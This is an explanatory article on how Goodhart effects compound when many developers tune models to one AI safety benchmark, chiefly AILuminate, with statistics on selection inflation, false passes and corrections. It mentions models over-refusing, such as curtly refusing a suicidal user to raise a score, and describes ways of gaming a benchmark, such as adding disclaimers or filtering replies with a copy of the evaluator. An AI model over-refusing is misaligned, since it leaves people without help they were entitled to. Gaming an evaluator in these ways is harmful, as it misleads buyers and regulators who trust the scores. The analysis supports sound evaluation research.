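# Why many developers optimizing one safety benchmark compounds Goodhart effects

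## What does it mean for many developers to optimize the same safety benchmark?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, meant to show how safely an AI model behaves. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these tests to compare versions of a model and decide whether to release one. Buyers and regulators also read the results. The score is useful as long as it tracks how safely the model behaves in real use. When developers work to raise the score itself, it can become a less reliable measure of that behaviour. This is called a Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it can grow when several developers work toward the same test.

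### From a prompt to a pass mark

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons. In version 1.0, which MLCommons still listed as its safety test in June 2026, each item is one prompt, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The official test has 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Some prompts imitate a user who asks bluntly, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The model gives one reply to each prompt. A group of other language models, which MLCommons has adapted for the job, then judges whether the reply violates the benchmark's rules.

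The score is the percentage of violating replies. MLCommons grades a model by dividing its score by a reference score. It takes the two best-scoring models that have under 15 billion parameters and are open enough for anyone to download, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. If the reference is 240 violating replies in 12,000, or 2%, a model earns "Good" with more than 120 and fewer than 360, and "Very Good" with 120 or fewer. "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1%, or 12 replies, regardless of the reference, which no system met when the benchmark was released.

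MLCommons sets no pass mark, but it designed the grades for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy or release a system. A buyer who accepts only "Good" or better in effect sets a pass mark of fewer than 360 violating replies. Most of the theory of Goodhart effects assumes that higher scores are better, so it helps to use the percentage of replies that do not violate the rules, which makes the buyer's pass mark 97%.

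A developer can raise that figure in several ways. It can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and keep the best one. It can collect the prompts that the model failed, write good answers to similar prompts and train on them. It can also increase refusals without retraining the model, either by changing the instructions that precede every conversation or by adding a separate filter that blocks suspect replies. All of this may make the model safer, and MLCommons supplies a second set of 12,000 practice prompts so developers can find and fix faults.

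The benchmark's rules prohibit techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety. For instance, a developer may not study the hazard categories and train the model to refuse those topics selectively. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. But MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to check compliance, and according to its self-assessment of version 1.0, it had not adopted a tight limit on how many evaluations a developer may run.

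Keeping the official prompts secret protects against memorized answers. It protects less against tuning to the style of the test, because MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool. Both sets therefore share any peculiarities in the pool's wording or choice of hazards.

Even without tuning, the benchmark score is only a proxy for true safety, which is how safely the model behaves in the uses that matter. Nobody can measure true safety directly. The score error is the benchmark score minus true safety on the same scale.

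*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes the score as a proxy of a proxy, because designers first turn an idea of harm into prompts and then reduce the models' replies to numbers. By a hand count that the paper presents as indicative rather than exact, 81% of the benchmarks test only risks that were already well known, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates.

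Such a rate gives every item the same weight, however rare the request is in practice. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its hateful ones. It therefore failed about twice as often on the hateful prompts. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, so users' estimated exposure was about six times as high for hate as for self-harm.

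### Four ways for the link to break

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. He did not give a formal mechanism, and later writers have applied the remark to very different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can see only a measure *M*, and so keeps the options whose *M* reaches some threshold. For a safety benchmark, *G* is true safety, *M* is the score, and the threshold is the pass mark.

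In the simplest case, regressional Goodhart, *M* is just *G* plus a random error. An option with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but its error was probably also high, so its *G* is on average lower than its *M* suggests. If a developer tests twenty equally safe checkpoints and ships the one with the top score, that checkpoint won by luck, and on a second test its score would on average fall back toward the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure, even an unbiased one.

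Extremal Goodhart occurs when people check how a score relates to a goal over an ordinary range, and optimization then pushes the score outside that range, where the relation no longer holds. In one model, the goal *G* equals the measure *M* plus *x* while *M* is below a boundary, and *M* plus *y* above it. In another, the measure contains an extra term that is negligible in the ordinary range but grows beyond it. On a safety benchmark, the gains up to a score of 95 might come from models that learn to withhold bomb recipes. The last few points might come from models that refuse anything near a dangerous topic, including a plea for help from someone with suicidal thoughts. A curt refusal to that person breaks no rule, so it raises the score even though it leaves them worse off.

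Causal Goodhart involves an intervention, and Manheim and Garrabrant give three versions. The regulator may set *M* directly or fix a variable on the path from *G* to *M*, and in both cases *M* no longer carries information about *G*. The regulator may also push a common cause of both to its maximum, after which only the leftover errors connect them. AILuminate provides an example of setting *M* directly. Under its guidelines, medical, legal, financial or electoral advice is acceptable if the reply contains a disclaimer, and annotators must not judge whether the advice is accurate. A developer who trains a model to attach disclaimers could therefore gain up to 1,000 of the 12,000 items, or 8.3 points, without making the advice more accurate.

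Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. In the simple model, an incentive changes the agent's goal from *G*ₐ to *G*ₐ + *M*, so the agent wants a high score in addition to what it already wanted. It then looks for a cause of *M* that the regulator overlooked and manipulates it. MLCommons keeps the make-up of its evaluator confidential for this reason. A developer with a copy could use it to block every reply it would mark as violating and get a perfect score, while the harmful replies it misses would still reach users. As Manheim and Garrabrant note, such an agent works through the other three mechanisms, so a single inflated score can have several of these causes at once.

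### Shared error and own error

To see what changes with more than one developer, it helps to split the score error in two. For developer *i*,

*Sᵢ* = *Tᵢ* + *C* + *Eᵢ*

where *Sᵢ* is the score, *Tᵢ* the true safety of the model, *C* the shared error, which is the same for all developers, and *Eᵢ* the developer's own error. Take two models with true safety of 93 and 95, a shared error of +3, and own errors of +2 and −1. The scores are 98 and 97. The less safe model comes out ahead because of the own errors, and both models look better than they are. The shared error plays no part in the ranking, but it helps to lift both over a pass mark of 97. If anyone averages the scores of many developers, the own errors tend to cancel as far as they are independent of one another. The 3 points of shared error remain.

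AILuminate's designers wanted above all to avoid passing harmful replies as safe, so its evaluator raises many false alarms for every developer's model, which is a negative shared error. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the reference system has the same bias, which reduces the effect on the grades. The bias can still change a grade, however. If a model actually violates the rules in 1% of replies and the reference does so in 2%, the ratio is 0.5 and the grade is "Very Good". If false alarms add one percentage point to each rate, the ratio rises to about 0.67 and the grade drops to "Good".

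The absence of expert attackers from the prompts has the opposite effect. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert attacker adapting to one model would elicit a substantially higher rate of violations. MLCommons has since built a draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly every system's score fell under attack. The part of the fall common to all systems belongs in *C*, and the rest belongs in *Eᵢ*.

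The luck of the draw in choosing prompts falls partly into both terms, because all models answer the same items. Write the chance that model *i* replies safely to item *j* as

*pᵢⱼ* = *Tᵢ* + *dⱼ* + *gᵢⱼ*

where *dⱼ* is how much easier than average the item is for models in general, and *gᵢⱼ* how much easier it is for this model in particular. (For the moment, let the pool of possible prompts represent real use perfectly, so that both terms average to zero over the whole pool.) In any actual test they do not quite average to zero. If the draw happens to contain few hard prompts, the mean of *dⱼ* is positive and every score rises together, which is shared error. The mean of *gᵢⱼ* favours some models over others and goes into own error, as does the randomness in a model's replies.

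With 12,000 prompts, these amounts are small. For a model with 2% violations, one standard error is about 0.13 percentage points overall and 0.44 within a single hazard category of 1,000 prompts. This calculation treats the prompts as independent, but suppliers were allowed to write some of them as variants of one seed, so the real figures are probably somewhat larger. Ghosh and colleagues name evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty they observed. Adding prompts would not reduce that error or make up for hazards that the test leaves out.

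### Do developers in fact share their safety tests?

The public record only weakly supports the premise that many developers optimize the same safety benchmark. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tabulated which of nine well-known benchmarks for safety and related qualities developers report for seven leading models. Developers reported results for five of the 63 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 36 of 63 in the matching table for nine capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and coding.

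| Model | Tests reported, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 |

GPT-5.2's only entry is StrongREJECT, a security test not listed for any other model in the table. Four of the seven developers report none of the nine tests, so only Anthropic and Mistral could have any in common. These models all date from 2025, and developers may have changed which tests they report for later models.

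A developer with an empty row may still have tested its model for safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which compares the documentation that developers publish alongside their models, finds that xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk (knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses), while OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covers attacks by several outside teams, biological risk and deception. Stanford HAI also notes that the laboratories run internal evaluations but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare. But rivals cannot tune their models toward a test that one company designs for itself and keeps private.

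Outsiders do run common tests. HELM Safety runs models from the major developers through the same set of benchmarks, and most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98. The scores might be this close because the models became safer, because developers tuned toward public tests, or because the tests are too easy, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. AILuminate's first results included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but MLCommons chose those four itself, on grounds of public interest, so their inclusion is not evidence that they optimized for the test.

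These documents describe patchy sharing of safety benchmarks, not a world in which every large developer tunes its models to one published score. Any argument about shared benchmarks is weaker to the extent that developers don't share them. It is still plausible that some developers optimize for the same tests. Several of the tests in HELM Safety are public, so a developer can train against them without ever reporting a result. MLCommons also aims AILuminate at purchasers and standards bodies, and if they came to require a certain grade, developers would have a clear reason to pursue it. Even developers who use different tests can share an error. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks in their review rely on isolated single exchanges, so most of them would miss a danger that emerges only over a long conversation.

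All four Goodhart mechanisms can occur with only one developer. A company choosing among twenty checkpoints is enough for regressional Goodhart, and a company that trains hard enough can push its score past the range where anyone checked it, or intervene on the score directly. The adversarial kind needs two parties, but these can be a developer and a buyer. More developers give a buyer more candidates, and so more lucky errors to pick from. They also make more attempts on the same items, and they can copy whatever raised a competitor's score. One problem does require several developers. If a buyer or regulator admits every model that reaches the pass mark, a shared error can put a whole market of models into use with the same weakness, and comparing their scores will not reveal it.

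## How much does choosing the best score among many developers inflate it?

A buyer who compares ten models on one benchmark will usually choose the one with the highest score. That score probably reflects luck as well as quality, so on average it is too high. This regressional Goodhart effect occurs even when every developer is honest, and it grows with the number of models, because a very lucky result is more likely among a hundred models than among ten.

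Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The paper describes an executive who picks the investment her analysts value most highly. Even if every estimate is right on average, her pick will on average turn out worse than its estimate. The same holds for benchmark scores, whatever the distribution of their errors, because the winning score is at least as high as the score of the truly safest model, and that model's score is right on average. The expected winning score is therefore at least as high as the best true safety in the field, which no winner can exceed.

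The same effect is known in statistics as the multiple-comparisons problem. Suppose an analyst tests whether each of ten models is safer than the rest of the field and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test. If the models are equally safe and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly safer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a hundred models, it is over 99%. The optimizer's curse concerns the average size of the largest error, while the multiple-comparisons problem concerns the chance that this error exceeds a given threshold.

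### The best of ten and the best of a hundred

The size of the effect is easiest to work out when all *k* models are equally safe and their errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each score is then the same true safety plus σ times a random draw, so the top score belongs to the model with the largest draw. If the draws follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the winner's expected error is

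σ × *m*(*k*)

where *m*(*k*) is the expected value of the largest of *k* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If a test has 500 prompts and every model replies safely to 95% of such prompts in the long run, one standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or 0.97 percentage points. The bell curve is only an approximation here, because the number of unsafe replies follows a binomial distribution. The chance that all *k* models have more than *j* unsafe replies is the chance that a single model does, raised to the power *k*. Summing this over every *j* from zero gives the exact expected number of unsafe replies for the best-scoring model.

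| Models tried | *m*(*k*) | Expected top score, bell curve | Expected top score, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 96.8% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 98.2% | 97.8% |

If ten developers each test ten checkpoints, and every checkpoint has an expected 25 unsafe replies, the luckiest of the hundred would have about 14. This inflates its score by only 2.3 points, but it cuts the apparent failure rate almost in half.

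The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts. For large *k*, *m*(*k*) is roughly √(2 ln *k*), though this approximation is still too high at *k* = 100 (3.03 instead of 2.51). Going from one model to ten adds 1.54 standard errors, going from ten to a hundred adds about one more, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 0.73. Ten developers who each submit one model therefore produce more than half the inflation that a hundred would.

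The length of the test matters more, since σ shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. With AILuminate's standard error of about 0.13 points, the best of a hundred equally safe models would look only about 0.3 points too safe. Sampling luck is a minor problem on a test of that size, but a much larger one on a test with 50 or 500 items, or in a single hazard category of a long test.

All of this assumes that errors are rarely far from average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the strength of the Goodhart effect depends critically on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. With long tails, optimizing the measure can even work against the goal. Random error from the choice of pass-or-fail prompts has thin tails, but other kinds of score error may not. For example, if one model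 in a hundred happened to use a style of reply that the evaluator almost always passes, its score might be ten points too high. That model would probably win, and *m*(*k*) could not be used to estimate how far its score exceeded its true safety.

### Models that fail together or differ in safety

Real models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their errors are correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two models. Each error can then be written as

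σ (√ρ *Z*₀ + √(1−ρ) *Zᵢ*)

where *Z*₀ is one random draw common to all models and *Zᵢ* is a separate draw for each. The common draw is part of the shared error and has no influence on who wins, so the winner's expected error becomes σ √(1−ρ) *m*(*k*).

With ρ = 0.6, the factor √(1−ρ) is 0.63, so in the bell-curve version of the example the inflation falls from 1.5 points to 0.95 for the best of ten, and from 2.4 to 1.5 for the best of a hundred. The scores still share an error with a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. Checkpoints from one training run probably resemble each other more than rival companies' models do, so a developer's tenth checkpoint is likely to inflate the best score less than a tenth developer would.

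Inflation also shrinks when models truly differ, because a clearly safer model can win without luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three alternatives whose estimates each have a standard deviation of 1. If all three are equally good, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. If each is better than the next by 1, the average excess is 0.54, and the chance of picking the best is 73%. At gaps of 3, the excess falls to 0.07. A simulation error in the original article had put the 0.54 figure at 0.22, which made the inflation seem to shrink much faster than it does.

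With many models, it is easier to describe the differences between them by their spread. Suppose true safety has mean μ and variance τ² across models. The scores then have variance τ² + σ², and the top score is on average √(τ² + σ²) × *m*(*k*) above the mean. A share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. For example, suppose the models average 95% with a true standard deviation of one point, and the test again has 500 prompts. By this approximation, the top model out of ten scores about 97.1% but has a true safety rate of about 96.1%. With a hundred models, the top one scores about 98.5% and has a true rate of about 96.8%.

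So a larger field gives the buyer a safer model but a more exaggerated score. When all the errors are about equally large, the top scorer is still the best bet, so regressional Goodhart isn't a reason to ignore rankings. The harm comes from taking the score at face value. In the field of a hundred, a buyer who did so would expect 1.5% of replies to such prompts to be unsafe and would get 3.2%.

### Inflation on real leaderboards

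*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 14 public benchmarks for language models. The benchmarks cover software repair, customer-service tasks, instruction following and the quality of written answers, but none is a safety benchmark.

One of them is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and had results for 173 systems when the researchers copied them. To estimate how much luck raises the top score, they drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the systems on that draw. They measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its own score on all 500 tasks, repeated this 5,000 times, and scaled the average excess to the full 500-task test. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks gives less weight to small gaps between the leaders, which may themselves be luck.

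Two systems tied for first place with 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that 0.90 points of that score came from selection. Thirteen systems had plausible ranks that overlapped with the leaders', and the third-placed system came first in 26% of the draws, compared with about 30% for each of the two leaders. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

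Across all 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. The largest value came from a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models, and the smallest from one with almost a thousand tasks. One benchmark with only 114 tasks had an inflation of 0.18 points because a single model was clearly ahead.

These values are far below what the formula for equally good models would give, which is almost five points of inflation on SWE-bench Verified for 173 equal systems with independent errors. The formula gives a higher value because most of the 173 systems were too weak to compete for first place, and the strong ones all faced the same tasks. It is better read as an upper limit, which real systems approach only when they are closely matched and fail on different items.

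The estimates also passed a more direct check. Xu and colleagues ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark and then scored the winner on the other half, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. The gap between the winner's two scores averaged 2.38 points, and their correction reduced it to 0.73. Selection error is about 1.4 times as large on half a benchmark as on the whole, so the uncorrected gap corresponds to roughly 1.7 points on leaderboards that use the full benchmark.

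Selection also happens within a single company. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used automated search programs to look for instructions that would improve eleven open models' answers to mathematics and law questions. When they picked the best candidate and reported its score on the same questions used to pick it, the score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search program.

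Only part of that gap is luck. The reference is a weighted average of all the shortlisted candidates, and the weights are nearly equal, so a candidate that really is better than the rest also lies above it. A cleaner comparison in the same data uses a rule that picks the winner on some of the questions, scores it on the rest, and averages over several such splits. By that comparison, the winner's own score is 0.7 to 0.9 points too high, though a little of this difference arises because choosing on fewer questions produces a slightly worse choice.

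The arithmetic doesn't depend on the content of the items, so we can reasonably expect similar inflation on safety tests of similar length with similarly close competitors. The tight cluster of scores on HELM Safety suggests that such competition exists. However, sampling error in percentage points is smaller near the top of the scale. With 500 items, it is 1.8 points for a model scoring 79% and about half that for one scoring 95%.

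### Can a calculation remove the luck?

Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable, but a well-known method removes the predictable disappointment. Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as uncertain and combining it with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, equates regressional Goodhart with the optimizer's curse and also recommends a Bayesian estimate to counter it.

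With normal distributions the correction is simple. True safety and the score have a covariance of τ², since the error is independent of true safety, and the score has a variance of τ² + σ². The best estimate of a model's true safety is therefore

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (score − μ)

which keeps the real share of the distance from the mean and discards the rest. Statisticians call this shrinkage. For a model that scores 97.3% on the 500-prompt test in a field that averages 95%, a true spread of one point gives an estimate of 96.2%. A spread of half a point gives 95.5%, and a spread of two points gives 96.9%.

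The correction shrinks all the scores by the same proportion if their error variances are equal, so it can change the ranking only when the variances differ. A comment under the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten labeled boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but random noise of up to 20 coins has altered their labels, and the highest reads 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. The commenter calls the remedy a sort of correction for multiple comparisons. Developers who share one benchmark answer the same number of prompts, so such reversals should be rare among them. They are more likely when a buyer compares scores from tests of different lengths.

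On this view, regressional Goodhart is a solved problem, and the view has some practical support. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a shrinkage method in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. They report that it reduced bias better than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

A company correcting its own results knows how many attempts it made, but an outside reader of a benchmark usually doesn't. A reader who already knew μ and τ for every checkpoint wouldn't need that number, because Bayes' rule would shrink a published score by the same proportion however many other checkpoints the developer had discarded. In practice, readers have to estimate μ and τ from the published scores, which selection has already distorted.

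Suppose ten developers each test ten checkpoints, all truly safe on 95% of prompts, and each publishes only its best result. The published scores average 96.4%, and the highest is about 97.3%. A reader who correctly guesses that the ten models are equally safe would lower the top score only to that 96.4% average, which is still 1.4 points too high. If the developers disclosed that each had tried ten checkpoints, the reader could correct for the remaining inflation too. Developers seldom publish such counts, and some have tested models privately on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, without disclosing it. Xu and colleagues note that selective reporting adds a bias on top of the one they correct, so a correction based on a public leaderboard accounts only for picking the best of the published scores.

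The error variance, σ², is also hard to estimate. A reader can estimate the sampling error from the number of prompts, but not the error from an evaluator that happens to favour one developer's style of reply, which also affects the ranking. A reader who leaves out this second error makes σ² too small and shrinks the scores too little.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian estimates defeat regressional Goodhart, and now holds that they do not fully defeat it. The *AISC team report* on Bayesian methods and Goodhart's law supports a similar conclusion, arguing that good priors are notoriously hard to specify and that optimization tends to favor options with little data, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. Bayesian correction is therefore a partial solution for a safety benchmark. The math is easy, and anyone with the complete record of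 attempts can apply it well, but buyers and regulators normally lack that record.

### Testing the winner again

A buyer can avoid most of these assumptions by retesting the winner on prompts that no developer has used, drawn from the same source. The winner's luck on the first set of prompts doesn't carry over to the second. In the example with a hundred equally safe checkpoints, the best one scores about 97.3% on the first test and averages 95% on the retest, and the buyer doesn't need to know how many checkpoints there were. The retest also has sampling error, 0.97 points with 500 prompts and about half that with 2,000, but this error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

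However, a retest on new items removes only sampling luck. If the original test omits a kind of harm, new items from the same source will omit it too, and a shared error of 3 points will remain. Some of the winner's own error can also persist. Suppose an evaluator's preference for certain styles of reply adds an error that stays with each model from test to test and has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With sampling luck included, the total standard deviation is 1.2 points, and the best of ten equally safe models looks 1.85 points too safe. On average, each kind of error contributes to this inflation in proportion to its variance, so a retest removes about 1.2 points and leaves 0.6. Removing the remaining 0.6 points would require a different evaluator, such as human judges.

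The buyer also has to choose the model from the first test and use the retest only to estimate how safe it is. If the buyer instead retests the five best models and picks the new top scorer, that model's score is again the highest of several. With five equally safe models, it would be too high by up to 1.16 standard errors, or about 1.1 points on 500 prompts.

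## How many unsafe models pass when many developers keep trying?

A regulator or large buyer that wants more than one model can set a pass mark and admit every model that reaches it. A false pass is a model that reaches the mark even though its true safety is below the required level. A buyer who picks one winner can make only one such mistake per test, but under a pass mark every false pass reaches users.

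Failed attempts can also go unreported, because a developer can release the checkpoint that passed without mentioning the others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few providers, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, could test several models privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Chatbot Arena ranks capability and has no pass mark, but a safety test with the same policy would also hide failures.

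### A hundred attempts at one mark

Suppose a model counts as safe if it would reply safely to at least 97% of prompts like those in a test. The test has 500 prompts and a pass mark of 97%, so a model passes if it gives at most 15 unsafe replies. A model whose true rate is 95% gives 25 unsafe replies on average, but under the binomial distribution it has a 2% chance of giving 15 or fewer.

If a developer tests five checkpoints of this quality and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Twenty such developers make 100 attempts, which raises the chance of at least one false pass to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. On average, 1.9 of the 20 developers would have a substandard model to release.

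Most groups of developers also include some with good models. Suppose five of the 20 developers have models that are safe on 99% of prompts and almost always pass, while the other 15 have the 95% model. If each developer tries once per round, an average of five good models and 0.3 substandard ones pass, so over many rounds about 6% of the models that pass are substandard. That share grows quickly as each developer makes more tries.

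| Tries per developer | Chance that a 95% model passes | Expected false passes | Substandard share of passers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.3 | 6% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.4 | 22% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.7 | 35% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 5.0 | 50% |

If a test wrongly passes 2% of bad models, the share of models on the market that are bad can still differ from 2%, because the two percentages have different denominators. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, for example, the agent reached the right outcome but broke the required procedure in 466 of 840 runs. That is 55% of all runs, but 80% of the 582 runs that would pass a check of outcomes alone.

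The number of tries is also a business decision. With a 2% chance per try, another attempt is profitable on average if passing is worth more than 50 times the cost of trying. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives a similar example for drugs, where a trial costs $10 million and approval brings in $1 billion. If the regulator wrongly approves 5% of ineffective drugs, a company that knows its drug is ineffective still expects a $40 million profit from a trial. If the error rate is 0.5%, the company expects a loss and has no reason to apply. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models how a regulator should choose its threshold when it anticipates that companies will decide this way.

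China's national standard for chatbots, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has been in effect since November 2025 and requires at least 90% of a model's replies to be free of 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a question bank. A model that is truly free of these risks in 88% of replies would pass a single draw of 1,000 questions just under 3% of the time. It would also have to meet the standard's two pass marks for refusals.

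The standard suggests that developers tune their models on a bank of risky questions and then test them again. 9to5Mac (2025) reports that specialized agencies help companies prepare and that the rules call for new questions at least monthly, so developers share a target more than a fixed set of questions. That target also covers more than safety in the usual sense. The risks listed in the standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), range from algorithmic bias to answers about China's political system.

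### When attempts resemble each other

The 9.6% figure assumes that the checkpoints' errors are independent, but the errors of similar checkpoints are correlated. If all five gave identical replies, the chance of a false pass would stay at 2%.

Real checkpoints lie between these extremes. In the bell-curve model with correlated errors, the chance that at least one of five checkpoints passes is 6.8% if the correlation between them is 0.6, and 4.1% if it is 0.9. The substandard share of passers falls from 22% to 17% at a correlation of 0.6 and 11% at 0.9. We would need the developers' own test records to know which correlation is realistic. Correlation between checkpoints would also lower the 87% figure, which would fall further if different developers' models also fail together.

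Similar prompts have the opposite effect. Benchmark designers often write several prompts from one template, and a model that fails one of them is likely to fail the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for this with a standard formula from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of *m* with a correlation of *r* within each family, the effective number of prompts is

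*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

If the 500 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they carry about as much information as 263 independent prompts. Scores then vary more, and the 95% model's chance of passing on a single try rises from 2% to about 7%.

### What a clean result can prove about rare harms

A test that a model can pass with 15 unsafe replies cannot rule out a harm that occurs once in a thousand requests. For very serious harms, testers therefore hope for a clean result, meaning no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a clean result in *n* trials gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

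Kaur calculates that bounding a harm rate at 1% takes 299 clean trials, bounding it at 0.1% takes 2,995, and bounding it at 0.01% takes 29,956. The largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100 items. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. The method compares two hypotheses, a harm rate of *p* and a rate half as high, and multiplies the prior odds of the higher rate by

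[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

Reducing those odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts when *p* is 1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. If the largest feasible test has 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when *p* is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that developers should rely on evidence other than benchmarks for such harms, but also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed harm.

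The algebra is correct, but the results depend on several assumptions. The harm rates are assumed, and they include only what the scoring rule counts as harm. If *p* were compared with a rate near zero instead of with half of *p*, the tenfold reduction at 1% would take only 230 prompts. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one mix of prompts puts no upper bound on harm under a different mix.

Retries also weaken the guarantee. A developer whose models have a 1% harm rate has a 22% chance of getting at least one clean result in five independent tests of 299 prompts each. Keeping that chance at 5% would require 457 prompts per test.

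Testing only one reply per prompt can also miss a fault. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested a small open model, with no safety instructions, on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. With five replies per prompt, 36 prompts produced at least one unsafe reply, and with 25 replies, 57 did. The share of unsafe replies stayed near 6%, but users who resend a request have more chances of getting an unsafe reply than testers who sample one reply per prompt.

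### What the corrections cost

The simplest correction is a stricter pass mark. The table shows its effect in the 500-prompt example, assuming independent errors. It also includes a second gate, another test on 500 new prompts that each developer may take only once. "Held back" is the chance that a safe model fails when its developer makes a single attempt.

| Rule | 95% model passes, one try | 95% model passes, five tries | 98% model held back | 99% model held back |
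|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15 unsafe replies | 2.0% | 9.6% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| At most 12 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 21% | 0.2% |
| At most 9 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 54% | 3% |
| At most 15, then at most 15 on new prompts | 0.04% | 0.2% | 9% | under 0.1% |

A limit of 12 unsafe replies keeps the chance that a developer with five tries gets an unsafe model through below the original 2%. A limit of nine keeps the chance below 2% across all hundred attempts combined. These stricter limits mostly hurt models that are only slightly safer than required and developers who try once. With five independent tries at the limit of 12, a developer would almost certainly get a model through if 98% of its replies were safe.

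*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, goes further and requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to clear the mark. Against a mark of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of trials is inconclusive after 50 trials and passes after 200. For the 97% mark on 500 prompts, this rule would allow at most seven unsafe replies. It would hold back 78% of models that reply safely 98% of the time and 13% of those that do so 99% of the time. A longer test would hold back fewer of these models, but the number of trials needed grows rapidly as a system's failure rate approaches the limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) shows for robot-control programs.

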